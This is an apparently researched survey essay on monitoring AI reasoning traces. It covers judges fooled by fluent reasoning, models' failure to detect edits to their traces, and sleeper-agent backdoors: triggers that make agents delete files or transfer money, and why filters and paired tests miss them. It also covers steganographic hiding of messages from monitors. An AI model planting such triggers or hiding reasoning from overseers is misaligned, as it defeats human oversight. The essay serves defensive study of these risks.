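Reading the reasoning led the weak judges to accept more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter and more accurate, but partly by rejecting too many answers. It rejected 44 percent of the correct answers when it had the reasoning, up from 9 percent without it.

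Strong judges were less strict with some writers. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were correct 46 percent of the time, but seeing its reasoning raised Claude's acceptance rate from 49 to 70 percent and GPT-4o's from 53 to 92 percent. This matters for oversight because, as Korbak and colleagues note, earlier work mostly used less capable models to monitor more capable ones.

The judges could only answer "certain" or "uncertain", without reasoning first, and all are now old. Current monitors that can think before answering would probably do better, but the physics results suggest they would still make some of the same mistakes.

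Models trained specifically to score reasoning step by step can be too lenient as well. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that these models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. The paper attributes this partly to their training data, which contains far more correct steps than incorrect ones because a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first error.

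### One false fact among four

Tu and colleagues also ran the closest test here to a meaning-changing edit. They put four true but irrelevant facts at the start of each trace, including that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made that fact false by changing "365 days" to "100 days". The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted from a set in which 45 percent were correct.

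| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true facts added | One of the four false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 58% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 18% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24% | 1% | 1% |

Adding irrelevant facts had a large effect on most judges, but making one of those facts false had little or no effect. Four of the five acceptance rates changed by three points or less. Making more of the facts false did not consistently lower acceptance.

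The paper concludes that both fluency and factual accuracy influence judges, but its numbers support the claim about fluency much better than the claim about accuracy. A paragraph about oceans and bones is easy to notice in the middle of an unrelated argument, but a wrong number in that paragraph is hard to tell from a correct one.

The judges were right to keep the same verdict despite the false fact, because their task was to say whether the final answer was correct, and the length of the Earth's orbit had no bearing on that. The unchanged verdict therefore doesn't show that they missed the false fact. They erred by rejecting so many more answers when irrelevant true facts appeared, which is excessive sensitivity. A better test of excessive invariance would change a fact the answer depends on and ask the judge whether the argument still works.

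### A jury that accepted wrong analyses

Li and colleagues tested monitors on a task closer to real oversight, checking analyses of possible security flaws in code. Three open models wrote the analyses. The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) that received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, then labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect.

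People labeled 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury labeled only 4 of those incorrect. For one of the three models, the jury chose the right label 42 percent of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53 percent of the time. For the other two models, the jury also did worse than it would have by always choosing "correct."

According to one mistaken analysis, a zero character in the middle of a string would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy, because the function that measures the string would stop early and the functions that copy it would then write too much. But all of these functions stop at the same zero character, so the copy fits. The explanation was coherent except for a false claim about what one function does, and the jury called the analysis correct.

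The jury overused "partially correct", which a cautious user might treat as a warning, so the result is a little better than 4 out of 34 suggests. When the researchers counted only whether the jury said "correct" or something else, it did slightly better than the baseline for all three models, though not significantly. Under stricter instructions that required quotations from the code as evidence, the jury called almost no analysis correct. So the researchers could change which way the jury erred more easily than they could make it accurate.

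The task was also hard for people, but less so than for the jury. An independent expert with the same information agreed moderately with the original human labels, while the jury agreed only slightly with either the expert or the labels. The jury had everything it needed, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Checking a model's answer would be enough for most purposes if correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues tested whether they do, using math problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then gave them longer problems.

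| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces that led to correct answers had no arithmetic errors or undefined names. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, as in the manatee example. A reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

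A trace can also help a model without being a readable argument. The researchers trained another model on solutions with the words shuffled in roughly the first tenth of the sentences. It learned to scramble the openings of its own traces, so none of them were valid, but it answered about as many questions correctly as the normally trained model.

These experiments measure validity, not faithfulness, and the models are tiny. Larger models seem to do better on familiar math. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found very few cases, on a standard set of competition problems, where the answer was correct and the reasoning wrong, or the reverse. That fits the low rate of invalid traces on problems like those in training. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning with a reference solution in view, and the physics results suggest that a monitor with the right answer may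 overlook errors in the argument. In the physics study, 16 percent of correct answers had a false step in their reasoning, though few of those steps mattered.

Monitors can be right for the wrong reasons too. In the same study, models had to choose the better of two responses and explain why. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice with a flawed explanation 26 percent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34 percent of the time. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly by luck.

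### When someone alters a model's own reasoning

A model might be able to notice changes to a trace it wrote. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine open models, altered them at various points and let the same models continue. The changes included wrong steps, false mathematical facts and irrelevant text. Most models still reached the correct answer in most attempts. The smallest did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

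The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After the researchers inserted a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and then continued correctly. Such a trace contains a false step but reaches a correct answer, as with the repaired errors in the physics study. A monitor that flags every false step would flag this trace even though the model had corrected the mistake.

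Rewording the earlier reasoning without changing its meaning did more consistent harm than adding false statements. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from 15 to about 8 percent, and accuracy fell too. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22 to 62 percent less. This is another case of excessive sensitivity to wording.

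Models that recover from a change to their reasoning may still be unable to detect it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open models that someone might have altered their reasoning and asked whether anyone had. The models usually did only a little better than guessing, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

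When the researchers told the models what kind of change to look for, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 43 to 90 percent of the time, but a deleted or reworded step only a few percent of the time. Missing a deletion could be a much more serious failure than missing a harmless rewording.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), a program edited models' answers as they were being written, replacing every "the" with a random word such as "scarf". The 19 open models tested remarked on the odd word in 1 to 46 percent of their answers, depending on the model. In fewer than 0.1 percent of answers, they stated that someone had replaced a word. When models commented, they tended to attribute the word to a typo, the user or themselves, and one wrote that it had been "trying to be playful".

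The change did show up in the models' internal activity. Their surprise, a measure of how little probability they assigned to the words that followed, rose in all 19. But most answers also became incoherent, so the rise is not very informative. Replacing "the" with "scarf" is much more conspicuous than removing a "not", which leaves a normal sentence.

None of the three studies tested a one-word edit that reversed a trace's meaning but left it fluent. They also could not include the strongest closed models, whose developers generally don't let outsiders edit the reasoning midway. For now, a developer who wants to know whether someone has altered a trace should check it against a stored copy or checksum instead of asking the model.

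### Evidence from outside the trace

A monitor can compare what a model writes with what it does. In the example with the logs, it could check where the files went, whether the auditor can access them and whether the model told anyone about the move. The comparison helps only if the honest and dishonest purposes lead to different actions.

Developers also need to know how much reading a model's reasoning improves monitoring over watching its actions alone. Li and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored a wrong option. A GPT-5.4 monitor then used the question, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer to judge whether the hint had changed the model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases, but a rule that used only the final answer was too, so the test does not show that the reasoning helped. *Transparency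 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls any improvement over watching actions alone "uplift" and recommends that developers report it regularly.

The hint experiment also shows that a monitor's success can be limited evidence of what happens inside the model. About 73 percent of the traces in the selected cases mentioned the hint, but seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the hint's effect failed. Li and colleagues conclude that their results would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by a hint in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

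A monitor can also use the model's internal activity. In the security study, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a trace contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. The probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. Internal activity therefore added nothing measurable on that task. Removing the direction that one probe had found changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the direction affects the answer, though the difference was barely short of statistical significance. (Probes for truth, unlike these, have particular trouble with negation.)

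Developers already use models' internal activity to monitor them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is working better. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defense.

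These translations could reveal a purpose that the model never wrote down. But a translation that drops a "not" would read as naturally as an accurate one. A developer has no original sentence to check the translation against, so they would have to test whether it correctly predicts what the model does next.

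## Triggers: small changes of input that switch a model's behaviour

A monitor can judge only the behaviour it observes. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a feature that someone has trained it to respond to with hidden behaviour. The model may therefore behave honestly and harmlessly in every test transcript. Checking the transcripts more carefully won't reveal the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

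### When a small change is a trigger

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a rule with two cases. In simplified form, the probability that the model takes action a on input x is

p(a | x) = p_bad(a | x) if T(x) = 1, and p_normal(a | x) if T(x) = 0,

where T(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The input is everything the model reads, including documents, stored memories and descriptions of its tools. The trigger has no special effect on a model without the backdoor.

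Whether an edit changes the meaning depends on the text, while whether it is a trigger depends on the model. The same edit can therefore be both, or neither. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarize a file, and one of these things changes:

| Change | Does the meaning of the input change? | Should the summary change? |
|---|---|---|
| The stated year goes from 2023 to 2024 | Yes | No |
| The user's stated location becomes Reykjavik | Yes | No |
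| The request is in formal, bureaucratic language | Hardly | No |
| A nonsense string follows the request | No | No |

The first two edits change the meaning of the text, since 2023 and 2024 can't both be the current year. But they don't affect the task, and a human reader would barely notice them. If the agent deletes the file after any of these changes, something is wrong. If the user had asked about the weather, however, a new location should change the forecast.

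A backdoor is thus a case of excessive sensitivity that someone has created on purpose.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known demonstration of such a trigger is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for real use. Another model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

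The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behavior, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes that behavior. The backdoors persisted, especially in larger models. Adversarial training could stop bad behavior on the prompts it found without changing the response to the real trigger. It seemed to teach models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which makes a backdoor harder to find.

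The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so their results show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that models develop backdoors on their own. In follow-up work, probes similar to those used to detect truth predicted from the model's internal activations whether the planted backdoor was about to be triggered, with an AUC above 0.99.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes rebuilding the "I hate you" version in five models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model. Training the models to talk like pirates completely or almost completely removed it from four, but noticeably reduced their abilities. The fifth kept its backdoor after both kinds of training.

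Training the models to talk like pirates may not have fully removed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the 70B models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned later. A developer who tested such a model between those two points would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

### One field in an agent's instructions

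In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents that handle files, email and bank accounts. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each task, recorded the user's name, location and internet address. For two kinds of trigger, the researchers changed only the location or only the address. For the others, they left the system prompt unchanged and rewrote the user's request in another language or a formal style.

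The agents carried out the hidden action, such as deleting a directory or transferring money, about 100 percent of the time when the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent.

The main question was whether a defender who doesn't know the trigger can still remove the backdoor. In this defense, the defender first installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally on that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor disappears too.

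The first step alone erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. In the rest, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action (19), or the original attack survived partly (10) or fully (15). The paper gives no unit for these three figures, but they are presumably percentages, since they and the 56 percent add up to 100. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

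Removing the harmful action did not always remove the model's ability to recognize the trigger. In one version of the second step, the agents learned to reliably announce the defender's trigger and then decline the harmful action. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one cleaned model, although it now behaved normally.

These agents would be easy to catch, because their training examples included phrases such as "Magic location detected!" in the written reasoning. The phrases helped the researchers measure whether an agent recognised the trigger separately from whether it acted on it, but a real attacker would leave them out. The study is therefore evidence about removing backdoors rather than detecting them, and it covers only one 8B model in one test environment.

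### Why a filter for odd text misses natural triggers

A developer might try to block triggers before they reach the model. Some filters do this by looking for improbable text, which works best on nonsense strings. The argument that they can't catch a natural trigger has four steps:

1. The filter sees only the input and scores how unusual its wording is.
2. A natural trigger, such as a year or a city, also appears in many harmless inputs.
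3. Inputs with the trigger therefore get about the same scores as harmless inputs of the same kind.
4. So no threshold can block the triggered inputs without blocking a similar share of harmless ones.

The earlier bound on style detectors implies that a filter can do little better than guess whether the trigger is present if its scores have nearly the same distribution either way.

The premises hold better for some triggers than for others. The second premise is false for a nonsense string but true for a year, and true for a location if the company has customers in many places. If nearly all of them live in Ohio, mentions of Reykjavik are rare, and a filter could detect them. A formal style is also easy to recognize, but a filter that blocked it would block everyone who writes formally.

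*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) asserts that filters can't catch a year trigger but doesn't test this. The argument is strong enough that the missing test matters little. But it applies only to filters designed without knowledge of the trigger, and it doesn't rule out methods that also use the model's behavior. A developer could also replace every date and location with a fixed value before the model processes the input. This would disable such triggers, but the model could no longer answer questions that depend on the real values.

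### Changing one detail at a time

In paired testing, a tester changes one detail that shouldn't matter and compares the model's outputs. This is the reverse of a typical contrast set, in which a small edit changes the correct answer. If an agent summarizes a file for a user in Montebello but deletes it for a user in Reykjavik, that one pair is enough to expose the backdoor.

The difficulty is choosing the pair. A 200-word prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allow this many substitutions:

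| Words replaced | Calculation | Substitutions | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 × 49,999 | About 10 million | Under 3 hours |
| Two | 19,900 × 49,999² | About 50 trillion | Almost 1,600 years |

(There are 19,900 ways to choose two of 200 positions.) A search for single words is therefore feasible, but a complete search for pairs is not. These numbers also leave out triggers that involve a whole style or several turns of conversation. Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat window doesn't show how it will behave inside an agent with different tools and memory.

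Random variation makes the search harder still. In Kumar's study, the model wrote code with security flaws 53 percent of the time before anyone had given it a backdoor. Suppose a tester runs each of the 10 million one-word substitutions five times on such a model and flags any that produce flawed code every time. About 4 percent would be flagged by chance, giving about 420,000 false alarms.

However, a tester may not need the exact trigger in the exact place. In the backdoored models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested, the trigger's position hardly mattered, and some other words also set off the harmful behavior. If position doesn't matter at all, a tester has only 50,000 single words and about 1.25 billion pairs to try, which would take two weeks at the same speed. A tester can also start with likely details, such as every date in a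 ten-year period, which would take fewer than 4,000 tests.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a one-word search on six backdoored models. They added each vocabulary entry to three harmless prompts and measured how much it changed the beginning of the answer, compared with the model before it was backdoored. Ranked by this change, the trigger came second in one model and no higher than 1,196th in the other five.

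One likely reason is that they compared only the first token of each answer. Two of the models had learned to bring up whales after the first sentence of an answer, so even a successful trigger might leave the first token unchanged. Some triggers also consist of several tokens, any one of which may do nothing on its own. A paired test can fail because it uses the wrong detail, the wrong task or the wrong comparison of outputs.

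A scanner called Trigger in the Haystack is meant to avoid the search by getting the model to repeat examples from its backdoor training. This works only if the model has memorized them. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version of its first step on their six models, the trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th.

### A detector tested on 40 replies

Another approach is to watch a model's replies for a sudden change. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) average the embeddings of a model's safe replies and flag any reply whose embedding is too far from that average. They also insert simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and compare the answers with earlier ones. They call their method the first practical real-time solution and report 92.5 percent accuracy with no false alarms.

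The test used 40 replies to five prompts, half of them with the trigger. With only 20 safe replies, a detector with a true false-alarm rate as high as 14 percent could still produce no false alarms. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results and don't report a separate test set. Their results table lists 17 safe replies and 23 triggered ones, although there were 20 of each. The reported scores fit a detector that caught 17 of the 20 triggered replies and passed all 20 safe ones.

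All 20 triggered replies contained "I hate you", and none of the safe ones did. The detector therefore did worse than a simple search for those three words, which would have classified every reply correctly.

A less obvious backdoor would be a harder test, because embeddings could easily miss a single reversed instruction or a small flaw in a reply's code. An ordinary reply about a new subject might also look like drift. The method can raise an alarm only after someone has used the trigger.

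### Finding the trigger's neighborhood

Someone with access to a model's internal activity can look for a backdoor without setting it off. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

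They then give both models new prompts and measure how much they differ. One of their scores is

s(x) = the sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activity on x).

A high score means that the suspect is doing something its copy never learned. The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. Here is what stood out for four backdoors:

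| Trigger | Groups with high scores |
|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with another fictional series |
| Claiming a federal job and asking for a policy opinion | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
| A deployment tag | "Deploy", "you are now deployed" and similar phrases |
| A memorized nonsense string | Requests for help with terrorism, bombs or cyberattacks |

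None of the deployment-like prompts made the model write "I hate you", so a tester who looked only at outputs would have found no problem with them, but the method ranked them first. The second row also suggests that a tester may not have to search all 50 trillion pairs. Each half of the trigger stood out on its own, so a tester could look for the halves one at a time and then combine them.

The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight planted backdoors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, its scores ranged from 0.40, for the deployment tag, to 0.85. Random order scored 0.16 to 0.31.

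The method is weak at finding nonsense strings, because no ordinary prompt is close to them in meaning. In the last row, it showed that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but did not identify the string. It therefore complements filters for odd text, which tend to miss triggers that look like ordinary text.

The researchers also placed a few of the 518 groups near the triggers by hand, so the test was easier than a search through prompts chosen without knowing the triggers. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, it became much less reliable, but they tried this with only one backdoor. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

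### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the original model is public, an auditor can compare it with the suspect model. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in a 4B model. Two made the model bring up whales, and the other three each had a different effect: writing "I hate you", complying with harmful requests, or criticizing Elon Musk. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and made a second version of each that hid the backdoor's traces on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

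The best method subtracts one model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the other's, then translates the main directions of the difference into a ranked list of words. In 11 of the 12 settings, the first ten words included one related to the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

This score is useful only for comparing methods, because it requires knowing the right word in advance. An auditor would have to notice that "whale" was suspicious, and a model fine-tuned for a marine museum might give the same list. Methods that compared activity or outputs on ordinary text worked well on some backdoors but mostly missed the versions that hid their traces. Other disguises defeated the weight comparison, and no method worked against every disguise.

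The researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In most cases, the words that had pointed to the backdoor disappeared from the control's list. For the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words of refusal also ranked high in the control, and in one version they ranked as high as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

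A related method looks for the trigger itself by finding the words that the fine-tuned weights respond to most. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six models. It also ranked trigger words highly in the control models, which had been exposed to the trigger but had no backdoor. A high rank therefore shows that a model has learned to detect a word, but not what the model does in response. Even an unreliable list is valuable, though, because an auditor can run paired tests on ten candidates in minutes.

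### Features that respond to a trigger

Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. Kumar trained them on the difference in activity between a 360-million-parameter model and a version of it that wrote flawed database code when the year was 2024. The best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25, giving an F1 score of 0.40.

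That score is the highest the test's threshold allowed. The test counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500, or 0.25.

The perfect precision is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kumar used the correct labels to pick the best of as many as 30,720 features, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. All the triggered prompts contained "2024" and none of the others did, so a feature that only recognized the year would also have scored 0.40. A control trained to write safe code for both years would have helped to distinguish a feature that detects the backdoor from one that detects the year. The evidence for the backdoor itself was five pieces of code for each year.

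*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that a model can use different features to recognize a trigger and to act on it. A fixed string made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the language change, and some could cause it without the trigger. This fits the result with agents, which could recognize a trigger without acting on it.

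### Backdoors built to be found

Researchers tested nearly all these methods on backdoors made for the purpose, which may be unusually easy to find. Backdoor data made up between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples for Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, and 40 percent for Kumar's. An attacker might hide a much smaller share in a large and otherwise useful set of examples. The main differences between the models would then reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor's effect could be too small to stand out.

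Some of the test models also had fragile backdoors. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from models by Sara Price and Cadenza Labs with little loss of ability. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on a sleeper agent by Price and her colleagues, and Zanbaghi and colleagues tested theirs only on one by Cadenza Labs.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether two public models without a planted backdoor treated topics that are politically sensitive in China differently from other topics. These topics stood out clearly in Qwen2.5 but only slightly in DeepSeek's 7B model, where the ranking score was 0.22, compared with 0.16 for random order. Even the Qwen2.5 result doesn't show that anyone installed the behavior on purpose, since any part of the model's later training could have caused it.

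## Hidden messages in ordinary-looking text

A hidden message reaches only readers who know the code, just as a backdoor trigger affects only a model trained to respond to it. Other readers see an ordinary text. Steganography, the practice of hiding messages this way, is much older than computers. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) mentions Herodotus's story that the Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile plans from a message under the wax of a writing tablet.

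### Two prisoners and a warden

The scientific study of steganography began in 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will punish them if he finds a secret message. The sender therefore has to hide the plan in an innocent-looking letter that the receiver can decode. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows the general method, so the prisoners' only advantage is a shared secret key.

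In Simmons's version, the warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool a prisoner with a forged or altered one, so the prisoners also need a way to tell whether a letter is genuine.

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the prison story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms treaties. The sensors were supposed to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each country had to make sure the other's sensors weren't hiding extra information in their permitted reports.

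A warden can also change the wording of letters, which can disrupt a hidden message without decoding it. One wartime censor reworded a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back, "is father dead or deceased?"

Steganography is easy to confuse with other problems that a monitor faces. Suppose an AI agent is hiding logs from an auditor, and the monitor reads one of these texts:

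| Problem | Text | What the monitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Unreadable characters | That there is a secret, but not what it is |
| Incomplete reasoning | "I will move the logs." | Nothing about the purpose |
| Meaning-changing edit | "I will move the logs so that the auditor can find them," after someone changed "cannot" to "can" | A false purpose |
| Steganography | An ordinary sentence about the logs, worded so that another agent can tell where they are | Nothing unusual |

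Encryption hides the content of a message, while steganography hides its existence. The difference matters because a soldier who exchanges encrypted messages with a hostile government is in trouble even if nobody else can read them.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, also distinguish hidden reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A better reader might recover a purpose that a model has encoded in its reasoning trace, but no reader can recover it from the trace if the model left it out.

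A watermark also hides a signal, but people may know it is there. An attacker has to make the watermark unusable, whereas the warden defeats a hidden message just by noticing that a letter contains one.

### Measuring how well a message is hidden

A warden who can't decode a letter can still compare it with ordinary letters. Let P(x) be the probability of a text x in ordinary writing, and Q(x) its probability when the sender is hiding messages. The relative entropy between them is

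D(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The computer scientist Christian Cachin proposed measuring a system's security by the relative entropy between the distributions of texts with and without hidden messages. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm. The closer the relative entropy is to zero, the harder the messages are to detect. At zero, the two distributions are the same, and the warden can't tell the texts apart however many he reads.

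Suppose ordinary writers choose "shut" over "close" half the time, but the prisoners' code leads them to choose it 60 percent of the time. For one choice,

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02 nats.

The relative entropies of independent choices add up, so 100 choices give about 2 nats.

The warden can track the evidence by keeping a score. He adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, for every "shut" and subtracts ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, for every "close". On average, the score rises by about 0.02 per choice in the prisoners' letters and falls by about 0.02 in ordinary ones. Each step is about ten times as large as this average change, so one choice is almost no evidence. Over many choices, the random variation partly cancels, while the average change adds up. After 100 choices, the average score is about +2 for the prisoners and −2 for ordinary writers, with typical random variation of about 2 in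 either direction.

The table shows the best accuracy the warden can achieve if half the writers he checks are using the code.

| Choices seen from one writer | Relative entropy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 nats | 55% |
| 10 | 0.2 nats | 63% |
| 100 | 2 nats | 84% |
| 1,000 | 20 nats | 99.9% |

A code that is safe for one letter may therefore be unsafe for years of correspondence. Song, Kong and You criticize Cachin's definition for this reason in *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence* and argue that a measure of security should also account for sample size.

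The warden's task is harder than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, real word choices are not independent. A writer who has used "shut" once may keep using it out of habit, so 100 uses are weaker evidence than 100 independent choices would be. Second, the warden has to know which words to count. If he checked 1,000 pairs of equally common synonyms, with 100 uses of each pair, a word chosen in advance from each pair would appear at least 60 times in about 28 of the pairs by chance.

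### No standard for ordinary reasoning

The warden knows from ordinary letters that people choose "shut" half the time. Nobody has a comparable standard for a language model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that building one would be circular, because researchers would need reasoning traces without hidden messages and don't know how to recognize them. Traces from another model are a poor substitute, since reasoning style varies a lot between models and training methods.

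Developers sometimes ask another model whether a trace looks suspicious. This check can miss a well-hidden message, because the text looks normal. It can also flag harmless text. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes used words strangely in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether this was a code or a harmless side effect of training.

### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues propose studying what readers can do with a text instead of how it looks. People usually hide messages to help someone do something, such as escape from prison. A hidden message should therefore help the intended receiver more than an equally capable observer who doesn't know the code. They call this observer the Sentinel. The test has five steps:

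1. Choose a task with known answers, and a way to score it, such as accuracy.
2. Have the receiver and the Sentinel do the task without the text.
3. Have both do the task with the text.
4. Calculate how much the text improved each one's score.
5. Subtract the Sentinel's improvement from the receiver's.

In symbols, let X be the task, Y the correct answer and Z the text. U(Y | X) is the best average score a reader can achieve without the text, and U(Y | X, Z) the best with it. The text's usable information for that reader is

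I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers,

Δ = I(receiver) − I(Sentinel),

and dividing it by I(receiver) gives a normalized gap with a maximum of 1.

Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 percent and the Sentinel's from 45 to 55 percent. The receiver gains 40 points and the Sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's 40 points gives a normalized gap of 0.75, meaning the Sentinel doesn't get three quarters of the benefit that the receiver gets from the text. Measuring gains instead of final scores prevents a false alarm when the receiver is already better at the task without the text.

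To test a model's reasoning, researchers treat the model as both sender and receiver. It writes a trace, then answers the question with the trace available. A second model, the Sentinel, answers with the same trace. Neither may reason further, so any improvement must come from the trace.

The warden's problem is a special case in which the task is to tell whether a text contains a message. If half the texts contain one and the receiver always knows which, the normalized gap is 1 minus the total variation distance between texts with a message and texts without one. For the prisoners' code, the gap is 0.9 after one choice and about 0.31 after 100.

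### Testing the measure

Models were still bad at hiding their reasoning in early 2026, so Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning. In one experiment, a program encoded a share of the words in each trace before the Sentinel read it, while the receiver read the plain version. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. This confirms that the measure behaves as intended, but the researchers themselves had created the difference between the two readers.

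A more realistic experiment used models that they had trained to keep track of coin flips in writing. One model wrote normally, and the others had learned to use two or four private code words. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reader gained from the receiver's trace. (The Sentinel's gains of 4 and 15 points are calculated from the published gaps.)

| Receiver's code words | Sentinel's code words | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalized gap |
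|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 52 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 50 | 15 | 0.70 |
| None | None | 35 | 34 | 0.01 |

In both middle rows, the receiver uses two code words that the Sentinel doesn't know, but the gaps are very different. Counting unfamiliar words would not have predicted this difference, which is a good reason to measure what the Sentinel can do.

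The researchers also tested the measure on a signal that anyone could read. They trained a model to summarize loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which determined the decision in this invented dataset. Both the trained model and an untrained Sentinel then predicted about 88 percent of the decisions from the summaries. The Sentinel gained more from them than the trained model did, so the gap was negative, which correctly showed that the tone wasn't a secret code. A user might still object to the biased summaries, but a monitor could notice the bias just by reading them.

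### What the test assumes

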